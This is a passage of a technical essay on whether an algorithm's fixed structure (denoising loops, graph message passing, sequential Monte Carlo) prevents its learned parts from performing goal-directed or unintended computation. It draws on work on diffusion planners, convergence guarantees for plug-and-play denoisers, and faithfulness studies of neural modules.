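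Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network that computes the exact diameter of a million-node graph needs a dw of at least about a million, such as ten layers of width 100,000. For a molecule with thirty atoms, the minimum is about thirty. Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee that a network can do the task, and computing the diameter also takes at least on the order of as many layers as the diameter itself. Still, the limits on dw rule out a lot on large graphs of roads or people and very little on small molecules. In the ring-detection experiments, small networks correctly classified every test graph at up to 16 nodes, but the best accuracy at about 40 nodes was below 80%.

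The number of rounds imposes a simpler restriction. In a network with three rounds and no readout, a node's output cannot depend on anything more than three edges away. Structure can therefore rule out any computation that needs distant information, whatever its purpose, but this limit does not rule out goal-directed computation that needs only nearby information.

### Proposals that look ahead

A proposal network can have any distribution, as long as code can evaluate its probabilities and it gives some chance to every candidate the target allows. The sampler's weights correct for the difference between the proposal and the target as the number of samples grows. A proposal has to compute a surprising amount to do its intended job well.

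*Inference Networks for Sequential Monte Carlo in Graphical Models* (2016) trained neural networks as proposals for sequential Monte Carlo, a method that builds up samples one step at a time. The sampler keeps many partial samples, called particles. It extends each particle with a draw from the proposal, weights it by how well it agrees with the evidence, and occasionally copies high-weight particles and drops low-weight ones. For example, a sampler might reconstruct a hiker's route from a few sightings. If the next sighting is across a river, a proposal that accounts for only one step ahead will send many particles to stretches of bank with no bridge, while a better proposal will move them toward the bridge early.

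*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) states the general result, which comes from earlier work on this way of training proposals. If the proposal network is flexible enough, the best proposal draws the next step from that step's distribution given the current state and all the remaining observations. The proposal learns to predict choices "favored by future evidence".

For the hiker, this is still ordinary inference, because the sightings have already happened and the proposal can't influence them. But if the steps are a robot's moves and rewards replace the sightings, a proposal that anticipates future evidence becomes one that picks moves because of the rewards they lead to. The sampling method hardly changes. Tolpin uses it for planning, where the unknowns are a policy's choices and the expected reward determines how probable each policy is.

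### The same algorithms choosing actions

Engineers already use all three algorithms to control things. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, built a planner called Diffuser by replacing the image in a denoising loop with a table of future states and actions, one column per moment. The loop starts from random numbers. In each iteration:

1. A trained denoiser makes the table look more like the sequences in its training data.
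2. A gradient step changes the table in the direction that raises the predicted reward.
3. The program overwrites the first state with the robot's actual state.

The gradient step plays the role that fitting the measurements played in image reconstruction. To make the robot reach a particular place, one can fix the last state as well as the first and let the denoiser fill in everything between, as if repairing a damaged photograph. Once the plan is complete, the robot carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. Janner and colleagues aimed for a design in which "sampling from the model and planning with it become nearly identical".

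They justify this with a device from the literature on control as inference, a variable that indicates whether a sequence of actions is optimal. Its probability rises exponentially with the reward, and planning means sampling sequences on the condition that the variable is true. If two plans are equally likely under the model and have rewards of 0 and −1, their probabilities after conditioning are 73% and 27%. This is a problem for the short argument even where its second premise holds, because a system that "only performs inference" can select actions for their outcomes if the distribution it samples from favours good outcomes.

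Diffuser keeps the preference for reward outside the denoiser so that Janner and colleagues can reuse the denoiser for other tasks. Huang, Balim and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, moved part of that preference inside. Their planner makes a four-legged robot walk, using a loop of denoising, reward steps and corrections that keep the motion within physical limits. They ran the planner in simulation, kept the sequences with the highest returns, and retrained the denoiser on them with weights proportional to exp(R/T), where R is a sequence's return and T is a constant. With T = 1, a sequence that scored 3 counts about 7.4 times as much as one that scored 1. The loss for each sequence is still the ordinary denoising loss, so someone who read only the network's name and the form of that loss would miss the change. Outcomes now determine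 what the network learns to produce, though it may have learned to produce high-return sequences without comparing outcomes itself.

Other systems have no separate reward step. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes diffusion policies, in which a network learns to predict the noise added to short sequences of an expert's actions, much as an image denoiser would. The network also receives the robot's recent observations. At run time it starts from pure noise and recovers a sequence of actions, which the robot carries out. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, use a closely related method at a much larger scale. A part with 860 million weights generates the actions, drawing on a vision and language model with about four billion. The system can fold laundry, make coffee with an espresso machine and peel vegetables. Its input can include a generated picture of how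 the scene should look a little later, and the actions are meant to make the scene match it.

Message passing is also used to control robots. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes NerveNet, a 2018 system that learns policies on a graph of a robot's body parts. *Beyond Fixed Morphologies* (2025) describes NerveNet's networks as agents trained for locomotion and lists several successors. *Morphology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Tensegrity Robot Locomotion* (2025) applies graph-based control to robots made of rods and cables. The designers choose the graph and the number of rounds, as a chemist would for a molecule, but the output moves a body and training rewards the movement. Graph networks have to relay information between distant body parts step by step, which can be a handicap here. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* reports a study in which a transformer, where every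 body part can exchange information directly with every other, outperformed them.

Sequential Monte Carlo planning needs the least adaptation. In the version that *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) summarises, a trained policy network is the proposal, and the target is an improved policy that accounts for estimated future reward. If the network gives an action a probability of 0.2 and the improved policy gives it 0.5, the sampler multiplies that particle's weight by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A physicist's importance weights have the same form. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* (2026) finds that several well-known control methods already compute these weights. In one of its examples, the algorithm uses 1,024 particles to extend candidate paths through a grid of obstacles and reweights the particles by their accumulated cost.

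| Fixed structure | Output when used for inference | Output when used to act | Source of the preference for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising loop | An image | A plan or a sequence of movements | A reward step in Janner and colleagues; also weighted training data in Huang and colleagues; expert demonstrations in diffusion policies |
| Message passing | A property of a molecule | Commands to a robot's joints | Reward during training |
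| Weighted sampling | Configurations of a physical field | Action sequences | The target distribution or the cost |

These systems show that the three structures permit goal-directed use, but not that a learned part trained for inference would acquire goals of its own. In every row of the table, somebody deliberately supplied the preference, as a reward, a cost function or demonstrations by people pursuing a goal. A denoiser trained on clean photographs with artificial noise added receives none of these.

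The theoretical constructions have the same limitation, since Liu designed the grooves by hand and Kratsios and colleagues assemble their networks operation by operation. Loukas states that a universality result cannot guarantee that a given training procedure will find the network it proves to exist. The two-pixel denoiser shows that the image loop does not prevent its learned part from returning an arbitrary function of the data. How likely training is to produce such a function, and whether that function would involve a goal, depends on the examples and the loss.

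## Restricting the learned part so that a guarantee holds

The two-pixel denoiser could return any function of the data because D was unrestricted. Many imaging researchers do restrict D. They take a position between the two described so far, that an algorithm's structure supports a conclusion once the learned part belongs to a class of functions covered by a proven theorem.

For denoisers, most of these theorems concern convergence, meaning that the loop settles on one image instead of cycling or growing without limit. Tan and colleagues list several conditions that researchers place on the denoiser for this purpose, and they describe guarantees for highly nonlinear denoisers as an open question. Researchers chose these conditions to make reconstructions reliable, not to exclude goal-directed computation, so what each condition rules out has to be worked out separately.

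### Denoisers that never move images apart

A denoiser is *nonexpansive* if, for any two images, its outputs are no further apart than its inputs. The gradient step is also nonexpansive when its step size is small enough, so with such a denoiser the difference between two runs of the loop cannot grow. This does not quite guarantee convergence. For example, rotating every image by a quarter turn is nonexpansive, but repeating it cycles through the same four orientations forever. The theorems therefore usually require slightly more, such as a D that averages a nonexpansive function with the identity.

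The condition is severe for the two-pixel scanner. From a black image, the first gradient step turns the measurement y into two equal pixels (m, m), where m = y/2. Suppose D keeps the fit exact, so that it returns (m + h, m − h) for some offset h that may depend on m. If two measurements have means m that differ by 1, the inputs to D are √2 apart. The outputs differ by 1 in the mean and by some amount δ in the offset, so they are √2·√(1 + δ²) apart. The condition allows at most √2, so δ must be zero and h must be the same for every measurement. A constant offset adds the same error to every picture, so it can't carry information about the patient.

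If the fit may be slightly off, the offset can vary a little. Suppose D may shrink the mean by 1%. The outputs are then √2·√(0.99² + δ²) apart, and δ can be as large as √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.14. For y = 10, D could return (5.66, 4.24), whereas shrinking alone would give (4.95, 4.95).

These limits hold for a single pass through D. Over many passes the offset can build up, because each gradient step corrects the fit to the measurement and D then moves the image again. For example, let D replace every image with the nearest one whose first pixel is three times its second. This projection never moves two points farther apart. With y = 10, the loop produces (6, 2), then (7.2, 2.4), then (7.44, 2.48), and approaches (7.5, 2.5), which fits the measurement exactly. The final offset is y/4, so it depends on the data.

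Nonexpansiveness still limits how quickly a change in the data can alter the image. Changing the data y by 1 shifts the result of each gradient step by at most 0.71, and neither step in a pass enlarges existing differences, so the image changes by at most 0.71k after k passes.

Requiring D to be nonexpansive also excludes the earlier erratic rule, where the offset was 2 for even y and 0 for odd y. Under that rule the loop settles on (4.5, 4.5) for y = 9 and on (5.5, 5.5) for y = 11. Each image fits its y exactly, so the gradient step doesn't change it, and since the loop has settled there, D can't change it either. The midpoint of the two images is (5, 5). A nonexpansive D can't move this midpoint further from either image, and any move would take it further from at least one of them, so D must leave it at (5, 5). When y = 10, the first gradient step reaches (5, 5), and the loop stays there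 instead of reaching (7, 3).

A nonexpansive denoiser can distort images, but a tiny change in its input cannot produce a very different output. This restricts hidden computation, although a function of a million pixels can still be very complicated even if its output changes only gradually.

### Denoisers that descend a known function

Another approach drops the limit on distances and requires the denoiser to move downhill on a function that one can write down. Hurault, Leclaire and Papadakis (2021), in *Gradient Step Denoiser for Convergent Plug-and-Play*, use

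D(x) = x − ∇g(x), with g(x) = ½‖x − N(x)‖²

Here N is an ordinary image-to-image network, and the gradient ∇g points in the direction in which g rises fastest. The function g is small for images that N hardly changes. Each iteration applies D, or a blend of D and the identity, and then moves to a nearby image that fits the measurements better.

Hurault and colleagues analyze the function F(x) = f(x) + λg(x), where f is the misfit to the data and λ sets the weight of g. They prove that F never rises from one iteration to the next, that the changes to the image shrink to zero, and that any limit is a stationary point, where the slope of F is zero. The proof requires a small enough step size, which the program can find as it runs by shortening the step and trying again whenever F has not fallen by a set amount. Engineers can plot F during a reconstruction, whereas nonexpansive denoisers do not,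 in general, have such a function.

A stationary point need not be the lowest point of F, and where the loop ends can depend on where it starts. Hurault, Leclaire and Papadakis (2022), in *Proximal Denoiser for Convergent Plug-and-Play Optimization with Nonconvex Regularization*, deblurred a photograph with a related denoiser. The result scored 29.4 decibels when they started from the blurred picture. When they added strong noise to the starting picture, the algorithm still converged, but the result scored only 12.5 decibels.

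A larger gap in the guarantee concerns g itself, because N can be almost any smooth network. The two-pixel scanner makes this concrete. Write s for the sum of the two pixels and d for half their difference, and let N be the troublesome denoiser from before:

N(x) = (s/2 + h(s), s/2 − h(s)), with h(s) = 1 + cos(πs)

This h is smooth, equals 2 when s is an even whole number, and equals 0 when s is odd. Working out the formula for g gives (d − h(s))², so

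F(x) = ½(s − y)² + λ(d − h(s))²

The only stationary point is s = y, d = h(y), which is the image (7, 3) for y = 10 and (5.5, 5.5) for y = 11. On any bounded range of pixel values, g is smooth enough for the convergence theorem to apply, so the algorithm converges to exactly the images that nonexpansiveness would have excluded. The theorem ensures that the loop descends F, and F includes whatever preference the network N encodes.

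The 2022 paper adds the condition that when x changes, the noise the denoiser removes, x − D(x), must change by less than x does. Hurault and colleagues prove that D, which replaced a proximal step in the classical algorithm, is then exactly a proximal step for a function φ that they can compute from g. But φ still comes from training, so the same gap remains.

The researchers also measured the condition rather than building it in. They added a penalty to the training loss to discourage violations, then measured the largest violation on test photographs. Without the penalty, the removed noise could change up to 3.27 times as fast as the input. A weak penalty reduced this maximum to 1.19, still above the limit of 1, and a penalty ten times stronger brought every test image below the limit. The researchers also checked the images produced during each reconstruction. For a new scan, the guarantee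 depends on the condition holding there too, which the same check could establish while the loop runs.

### What the restrictions cost

The 2021 restriction reduces performance very little. The gradient-step denoiser came within about 0.05 decibels of a larger unrestricted network that took seven times as long to run, and did slightly better than an unrestricted network of its own size.

Hurault and colleagues compared the methods on deblurring, with ten kinds of blur and three levels of noise in the measurements. The scores are in decibels, and higher is better:

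| Denoiser | 1% noise | 3% noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, no convergence guarantee | 31.93 | 28.30 | 26.82 |
| Gradient-step | 31.70 | 28.28 | 26.86 |
| Proximal | 30.57 | 27.80 | 26.61 |
| Nonexpansive | 30.25 | 27.06 | 25.30 |

The last two rows use the same loop, so the difference between them reflects the denoiser. Requiring it to be nonexpansive lowers the score by a further 0.3 to 1.3 decibels, or by 1.9 decibels when the task is to triple an image's resolution at the lowest noise level. The unrestricted method scores well because it stops after eight iterations. When the researchers ran it for 2,000 iterations, it did not settle.

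The proximal denoiser's low score at 1% noise has a different cause. The convergence proof for that loop limits how much weight the measurements can have, which hurts most when the measurements are good. The same denoiser scored 31.54 in a different loop without this limit, but the proof for that second loop needed a hard-to-verify assumption about the denoiser's outputs. *Convergent plug-and-play with proximal denoiser and unconstrained regularization parameter* removes the limit without that assumption by blending the denoiser with the identity. Part of the loss in score therefore came from the proof technique and was recovered with better mathematics.

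The loss of accuracy from requiring nonexpansiveness is harder to avoid, because the best possible denoiser can be expansive. Suppose a pixel is either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. If the noisy value is 5, the best estimate is 5. If it is 6, then 10 is about twelve times as likely as 0, and the best estimate is 9.2. The inputs are 1 apart, but the outputs are 4.2 apart. A nonexpansive denoiser would have to keep the outputs at most 1 apart, which blurs the boundary between dark and bright. The ideal denoiser also breaks the condition for the proximal denoiser, since the noise it removes changes by 3.2 between the two inputs.

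### The exact denoiser, and the wrong training data

"Best" in that example means having the smallest average squared error. Pritchard and Parhi (2025), in *Nonasymptotic Convergence Rates for Plug-and-Play Methods With MMSE Denoisers*, study denoisers that achieve this minimum exactly. Such a denoiser returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced its input, weighted by how probable they are. A classical identity, Tweedie's formula, expresses it as

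D(z) = z + σ² ∇log p(z)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability density of noisy images. The last factor is the score that appeared in Liu's result on diffusion models, so an exact denoiser and an exact score amount to the same thing.

Earlier work had shown that this D is always a proximal step for some function φ. Pritchard and Parhi prove that φ is weakly convex, meaning that adding ½‖x‖² to it produces a convex function, which has no separate valleys. φ itself may have several valleys, but its downward curvature is limited. They use this to show that after k iterations, a measure of the distance from a stationary point is at most of order 1/√k, so making it ten times smaller can take a hundred times as many iterations. The theorem covers the expansive denoiser in the 0-or-10 example as long as the gradient step is small enough.

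Requiring the denoiser to be exact limits what hidden computation can do far more than requiring convergence does. The distribution of clean images and the noise level determine the exact denoiser's output for every input. A network that matched this D could still compute other things internally, but they couldn't affect the picture. Training only approximates the exact denoiser, though, and a small error leaves room for faint patterns. Pritchard and Parhi also note that many of the most effective denoisers fall outside the assumptions that convergence proofs usually make.

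Exactness also depends on which clean images the loop is meant to recover. The projection that led to (7.5, 2.5) is close to what an excellent denoiser would learn from training pictures whose first pixel is nearly always three times as bright as the second. That makes (7.5, 2.5) a good reconstruction if the patients' images are like those pictures, but a bad one if most of them have two equal pixels. The loop converges just as smoothly in either case.

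Xu, Li and Tang (2026), in *A New Convergence Analysis of Plug-and-Play Proximal Gradient Descent Under Prior Mismatch*, analyse this situation. They compare a denoiser trained on the wrong images with the one that the task calls for. The right denoiser has its own objective, F, and at each iteration k the wrong denoiser's output falls short of the best value in the right denoiser's proximal problem by some amount of at most ε_k. After t iterations, the average squared slope of F along the way is at most

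(1/t) · C₁ · (F(x₀) − F*) + (1/t) · C₂ · (ε₁ + … + ε_t)

where x₀ is the starting image, F* is a lower bound on F, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term shrinks as the loop runs. The second shrinks to zero only if the errors do, and the theorem's promise of a vanishing slope requires their sum to stay finite. With moderate values for the smoothness constants, C₂ is 40. If the wrong denoiser keeps making an error of 0.01, the bound levels off at 0.4 however long the loop runs.

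The images may still converge when the denoiser was trained on the wrong data. If that denoiser meets the proximal condition, the 2022 theorem applies, and the loop converges to a stationary point of an objective built from the wrong images. A plot of that objective would fall steadily and flatten out, so it would not reveal whether the training data was suitable. Checking that requires other evidence, such as a comparison of reconstructions with the known anatomy of patients.

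Xu and colleagues also analyse a remedy that treats the denoiser as a black box. It rotates or mirrors the image, applies D, undoes the rotation or mirroring, and averages the results over all such transformations. If clean images are equally likely in every orientation, this procedure does not change the right denoiser, while errors that depend on orientation partly cancel. In the two-pixel scanner they cancel completely. The denoiser that turned (5, 5) into (7, 3) gives (3, 7) when the pixels are swapped before and after, and the average is (5, 5). But in a real image, an error can be tied to something in the picture, such as a false spot beside every rib. That error turns with the image, so averaging does not remove it.

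### Unrolled networks with little left to learn

In an unrolled network the learned quantities may be whole matrices, and one can ask how many of them need to be free. Three related papers on sparse coding found that very few do. LISTA's update was x_{k+1} = h_θ(Wy + Sx_k), with W, S and θ learned. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and Its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, proved that if such a network is to recover all sufficiently sparse codes as its depth grows, its later layers must approach the relation S = I − WA. The update then becomes

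x_{k+1} = h_θ(x_k + W(y − Ax_k))

W now acts only on the discrepancy between the data and the current guess. Once the guess fits the data, W has no effect and only the shrinkage by θ remains.

*ALISTA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) goes further and calculates W from A without any training data. Training sets only a step size and a threshold for each layer, and the network performs about as well as one with learned matrices. For a 16-layer network with 250 measurements and codes with 500 entries, training sets 32 numbers in ALISTA, compared with about six million if every layer had its own learned W and S.

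Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019) reached a similar design in *Learning Step Sizes for Unfolded Sparse Coding* by fixing the objective that the classical algorithm ISTA minimises and asking which unrolled networks converge to its solution. They proved that, for a large class of networks, convergence requires the last layers to be ISTA with learned step sizes. They also built a network that learns only the step sizes, and found it competitive with other designs when the codes were sparse enough. The restriction can therefore reduce accuracy on less sparse problems.

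These numbers are the same for every input, like the base station's 45 step sizes, so they can respond to a particular feature of the data only as the classical algorithm would. The proofs about free matrices are weaker because they describe late layers of a deep network, while LISTA's appeal is that it needs few layers. None of these results covers an unrolled network with a large denoiser in each layer.

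### Staying close to a known algorithm

Zhang and colleagues prove an accuracy guarantee for their method of keeping trained weights close to an algorithm. Training starts from the algorithm's own weights, Θ₀, and the guarantee covers every network whose weights lie within a distance R of Θ₀. It bounds the gap between a network's error rate on new examples and its error rate on M training examples, where an answer counts as correct only if it wins by a set margin. The bound is proportional to R/√M, so halving R gives roughly the same bound with a quarter of the data.

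They tested the idea on texture recognition. The starting algorithm was the scattering transform, which passes an image through a fixed series of filters and averages the results. With very little training data, their network was more accurate than all the alternatives, including the untrained transform and the same network started from random weights. On the least texture-like of the four datasets, a rival design overtook it as the training data grew, which one would expect when the starting algorithm suits the task poorly. After training, the filters still looked like the original ones.

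This bound concerns accuracy on examples like those in the training set, but an accurate network can still compute something unintended. The theorem also needs a stability condition that is more relevant to this problem. Within the radius, changing the weights by a distance of at most τ must change the outputs by at most some small amount ε. The trained weights are at most R from Θ₀, so about R/τ steps of length τ are enough to reach them. If the condition holds for every input, each step changes the output by at most ε, and the trained network's output differs from the algorithm's by at most about ε·R/τ. For R = 3τ and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.3.

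In a reconstruction loop, a limit like that would stop a denoiser from adding a large false structure. It would still permit a faint pattern, which could depend on the data in a complicated way because the limit restricts only the pattern's size. Applying the method to imaging would also take new work. Zhang and colleagues describe it as mainly suited to classification, and in practice they discouraged movement with a penalty in the loss, which does not enforce a strict radius.

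### Discrete states that one can check

Small deviations are a problem because weights and pixels vary continuously. A network that can only be in one of a few states cannot deviate slightly from them. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) trained networks to imitate classical algorithms on graphs while restricting them to a finite set of states. Quantities such as edge lengths are handled separately, and the design restricts how they can influence the states. The trained networks made no errors on the tests, and the researchers could prove that the learned algorithms are correct for any input.

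Such a proof is possible in a simple case, finding every node that can be reached from a starting node. Each node needs only two states, reached and not reached. A node becomes reached if a neighbour already is, and otherwise keeps its state. If the network's rule depends only on the node's own state and on whether any neighbour is reached, there are four cases, and checking all four verifies the rule for graphs of every size. A network with continuous states has no such list of cases. Narrowing a graph network's messages is a milder restriction of the same kind, whereas a sampler can leave its proposal unrestricted and correct it with an accept–reject step.

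This certainty requires a known algorithm. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova supervised each change of state during training, so they needed to know the correct intermediate steps. In *Modular Neural Computer*, Leon (2026) worked out the weights by hand instead of training them, because he had found that a network with an external memory could learn to pick the smallest number from a short list but became unreliable on much longer ones.

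His network stores every intermediate value in memory cells that people can read. At each step, a controller selects one small module and the cells that the module reads and writes. For example, to find the minimum of the list 7, 3, 5, the network uses one module to copy 7 into a result cell. A second module compares 7 with 3 and stores 3, then compares 3 with 5 and keeps 3. A third module stops the process. The comparison is exact because the smaller of a and b equals (a + b − |a − b|)/2. After each step, the result cell holds the minimum of the numbers read so far, so the procedure is provably correct for any list that fits in memory.

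In his last example, Leon compiled A*, a standard search algorithm for finding the shortest route, into a network for one particular graph with seven places. The network records partial routes, repeatedly extends the one with the lowest estimated total length, and finds the shortest route, which has length 8. It has no unintended computation, since every weight is there to carry out a step of A*. But it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, with the length of the route as its objective. Applying the same construction to an algorithm that plans actions would give a network that provably plans actions.

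## What trained parts are found to compute

Leon set his weights by hand. When training sets the weights, someone has to compare each learned part's output with its intended role. Researchers have done this for systems that answer questions, predict the motion of particles and reconstruct images. They often found that learned parts did something other than what was intended, even though the systems' final answers were good.

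### A counting module that also looks for the dogs

Neural module networks answer a question by running a short program whose steps are trained networks. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked those steps one by one. For the sentence "All the dogs are black" and two photographs, the program finds the dogs, filters for the black ones, counts both groups and tests whether the counts are equal. An object detector first draws boxes around things in the photographs. The *find* module should then give a high probability to each box with a dog in it, and *filter* should pass on only the boxes with black dogs. The researchers supplied the correct program for every sentence, so no error could come from running the wrong steps.

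The study measured *module-wise faithfulness*, the degree to which each module's output matches its intended role. Experts drew the boxes that each step should have selected in 536 examples. The score, F1, is high when a module selects most of the experts' boxes and few others. The highest achievable score was 0.89 rather than 1 because the detector sometimes offers no suitable box.

| Counting module and training | Correct answers | Faithfulness (F1) |
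|---|---|---|
| Flexible network that also receives image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Plain sum of the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small network without image features | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small network, with *find* and *filter* pretrained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small network, pretrained modules, irrelevant words hidden from each module | 68.7% | 0.47 |

A conventional network with no modules answered 71.7% correctly. Someone who looked only at the answers would have judged the least faithful version to be the most successful modular design.

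The flexible counting module receives the probabilities from the earlier steps and a description of what each box contains. It sums the descriptions, weighted by the probabilities, and turns the result into a number. Since the descriptions cover what the objects are and what they look like, the module can count the black dogs largely by itself. Training then does little to correct *find*, because the final error is small whenever the count is right. In one example, *find* gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, and the module still produced the correct count of three.

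A plain sum removes that option. If the right count is three, the probabilities have to add up to three, so an error in the count shows whether they should rise or fall. But a plain sum also counts twenty boxes at 5% each as one dog, and counts a dog twice when two overlapping boxes surround it. The small network in the table learns to discount both the low-probability boxes and the duplicates. It has fewer than 300 weights and never receives the image features, so it cannot recognise dogs.

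Work can also shift to an earlier step. Language networks represent each word in the context of its sentence, so the vector for "dogs" may also encode "black". *Find* can then select only the black dogs, which leaves *filter* with nothing to do. In one photograph, *find* should have selected some llamas but selected none, presumably because the sentence was about llamas eating and these llamas weren't eating. When the researchers hid the other words in the sentence, *find* selected the llamas.

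Even in the most faithful version, the *find* module performed unevenly, averaging 0.71 on dogs, which are common in the data, and 0.05 on safety pins. An engineer who tested it only on familiar animals would have overestimated its performance.

Subramanian and colleagues found much the same in a system that answers questions about passages of text. They measured an error that grows as a module gives less probability to the phrases it should select. On 215 questions, training some modules directly on the numbers and dates they should output cut this error from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing raised the error to 8.4. If a question concerns the longest touchdown and the program has no sorting step, *find* has to pick out the longest one, although its role is to return every touchdown.

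Good results on unfamiliar questions are not a dependable sign of faithful modules either, because the evidence linking the two is mixed. In tests on photographs with longer programs and new combinations of steps, the least faithful version tended to do best. On text, when the training questions were about maxima and the test questions were about minima, training the modules directly raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3.

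### Messages that match the forces, and messages that don't

Most graph networks, like the earlier ones for molecules, have no correct message to compare the learned ones with. Networks that model moving particles are an exception. A particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces from the others, divided by its mass, so the message from one particle to another could be the force it exerts. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, 2020) trained graph networks to predict accelerations in simulations of four or eight particles, without including forces in the training data, and then checked whether the messages were forces.

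For each network, the researchers took the message components that varied most (two or three, depending on the dimension of the space) and measured how well combinations of the true force components reproduced them. An R² of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means none. When messages had 100 components, R² was between 0.000 and 0.036 in all eight systems. When messages had only as many components as the space has dimensions, it was between 0.947 and 1.000.

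A third version kept the 100 components but added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the components' absolute size and pushes unneeded ones towards zero. R² was then at least 0.977 in six systems, but 0.004 and 0.002 in the two systems with charged particles.

| System | Message | R² with true forces | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, two dimensions | 100 components | 0.032 | 0.047 |
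| | 2 components | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| | 100 with L1 penalty | 1.000 | 0.045 |
| Force falling as 1/r, three dimensions | 100 components | 0.000 | 0.051 |
| | 3 components | 1.000 | 0.050 |
| | 100 with L1 penalty | 1.000 | 0.055 |
| Charges, three dimensions | 100 components | 0.013 | 1.2 |
| | 3 components | 0.980 | 0.99 |
| | 100 with L1 penalty | 0.002 | 0.94 |

Prediction error is a poor guide to whether the messages match the forces. For charges in three dimensions, the network with the L1 penalty had the lowest prediction error of the three networks, although its largest message components were almost unrelated to the forces.

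Cranmer and colleagues sketch why narrow messages end up as forces. Leave mass aside and suppose that the update function U predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours. With a single neighbour, whose message is m and whose force is f, this means U(m) = f. With several neighbours, U receives the sum of the messages and must return the sum of the forces:

U(m₁ + m₂ + …) = f₁ + f₂ + … = U(m₁) + U(m₂) + …

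For a given state of the receiving particle, a continuous function with this property is linear, so U multiplies the message by a matrix. If messages and forces have the same number of components and the matrix is invertible, each message is the force multiplied by the inverse matrix, which may rotate or stretch it.

A message with more components than the force can also carry other information. In two dimensions, let the message be (f₁ + s, f₂, −s), where f₁ and f₂ are the components of the force and s is any quantity. If U adds the first and third components, s cancels and the prediction is perfect. Here s plays the same role as h did for the two-pixel scanner. If s varies much more than the force does, it dominates the components that Cranmer and colleagues examined, so an R² near zero doesn't mean that the force is missing from the message. U may be able to extract the force from a combination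 of components that a reader of the largest ones would miss.

The argument is also weaker than it looks when each particle always receives the same number of messages. Each message could then include some function of the receiving particle's own state, because U takes that state as an input and can subtract the total. The near-perfect match for narrow messages is therefore partly an experimental finding. The match was close enough for Cranmer and colleagues to replace some of the trained message functions with short formulas.

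### Loops that work for ten iterations

In image reconstruction, a simple test of a learned part is to run the loop for longer. If each iteration improves the image, a network trained with ten iterations should not make the image worse on an eleventh. Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2021), in *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, tried this with unrolled networks that use the same weights in every iteration. On deblurring and on recovering faces from a quarter of the usual measurements, a network trained for ten iterations worked well at about ten but produced markedly worse images when run for longer or shorter.

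For example, suppose the right answer is a number y, and a loop starts from zero and adds y/10 in each pass. After ten passes it is exactly right, but after twenty it has reached 2y. Another loop also starts from zero but closes half of the remaining gap in each pass. After ten passes it is still off by about 0.1%, and more passes bring it closer. A training loss computed only on the tenth output is slightly lower for the first loop, even though the second behaves like an optimisation algorithm and the first does not.

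Gilton and colleagues trained *deep equilibrium* networks, which repeat the same step until the image stops changing, by applying the loss to that final image. With the proximal version of the loop, these networks scored between 0.05 and 1.86 decibels higher than unrolled networks across five tasks, and users could stop the loop early or late without ruining the image. They were slower, taking 1.17 seconds instead of 0.25 for a fourfold accelerated scan.

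A review from the following year, *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees* (2022), describes the same weakness in unrolled networks generally, which engineers usually train with 20 iterations or fewer because of memory limits. In *i-DEQ* (2026), Clerc, Renaud and colleagues found that standard equilibrium networks became unstable during training when allowed 100 or 200 iterations per image. They added momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and a rule that resets it when the image has changed too much. Training then stayed stable, and reconstruction was two to five times faster. Their learned part is the gradient-step denoiser of Hurault and colleagues, so the loop also has a known function to descend.

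A network that settles on an image doesn't necessarily denoise well. Training an equilibrium network adjusts its learned part until the final image is right, and a part that removes noise badly could still achieve that. *Multi Task Denoiser Training for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) measured how retraining a denoiser for reconstruction affects its performance. Training on three tasks improved all three, including a gain of 4.08 decibels in filling in missing pixels. But the retrained network scored 6.90 decibels lower than the original denoiser on a task it wasn't trained for, recovering full colour from a sensor that records one colour per pixel. Keeping ordinary denoising among the training tasks largely fixed this, with an average gain of 1.12 decibels over the original.

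### Stages that hardly improve the picture

Chen and colleagues followed the image through 30 stages of an unrolled network that had separate weights in each stage and was trained only on its final output. The estimates after each of the first twenty stages were barely better than the estimate after the first, so most of the improvement came at the end. Extra stages were also nearly useless for accuracy until the loss scored every intermediate image. With measurements numbering 40% of the pixels, the results in decibels were:

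| Stages | Loss on the final image only | Loss on every stage's image |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31.70 | 31.87 |
| 15 | 30.20 | 33.68 |
| 30 | 31.31 | 34.05 |

Here, training each stage to do its named job improved the final answer, whereas in the dog-counting experiment there was a trade-off between the two. Chen and colleagues suspect that the usual loss leaves training stuck in poor solutions.

Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) report a similar result in *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* for problems such as dividing power among wireless transmitters. One of their networks searches for the point where an objective is flat. When they trained it on final outputs alone, its estimates changed erratically from layer to layer, and a second network that depended on it missed the optimum. They then required each layer to reduce the steepness of the objective by a set factor, on average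 over the training problems. With this requirement and a matching one for the second network, the networks' paths resembled those of the classical algorithm, with mild oscillations, and the networks performed better on unfamiliar problems. Because the requirement holds only on average, a layer can still worsen the result on a particular problem.

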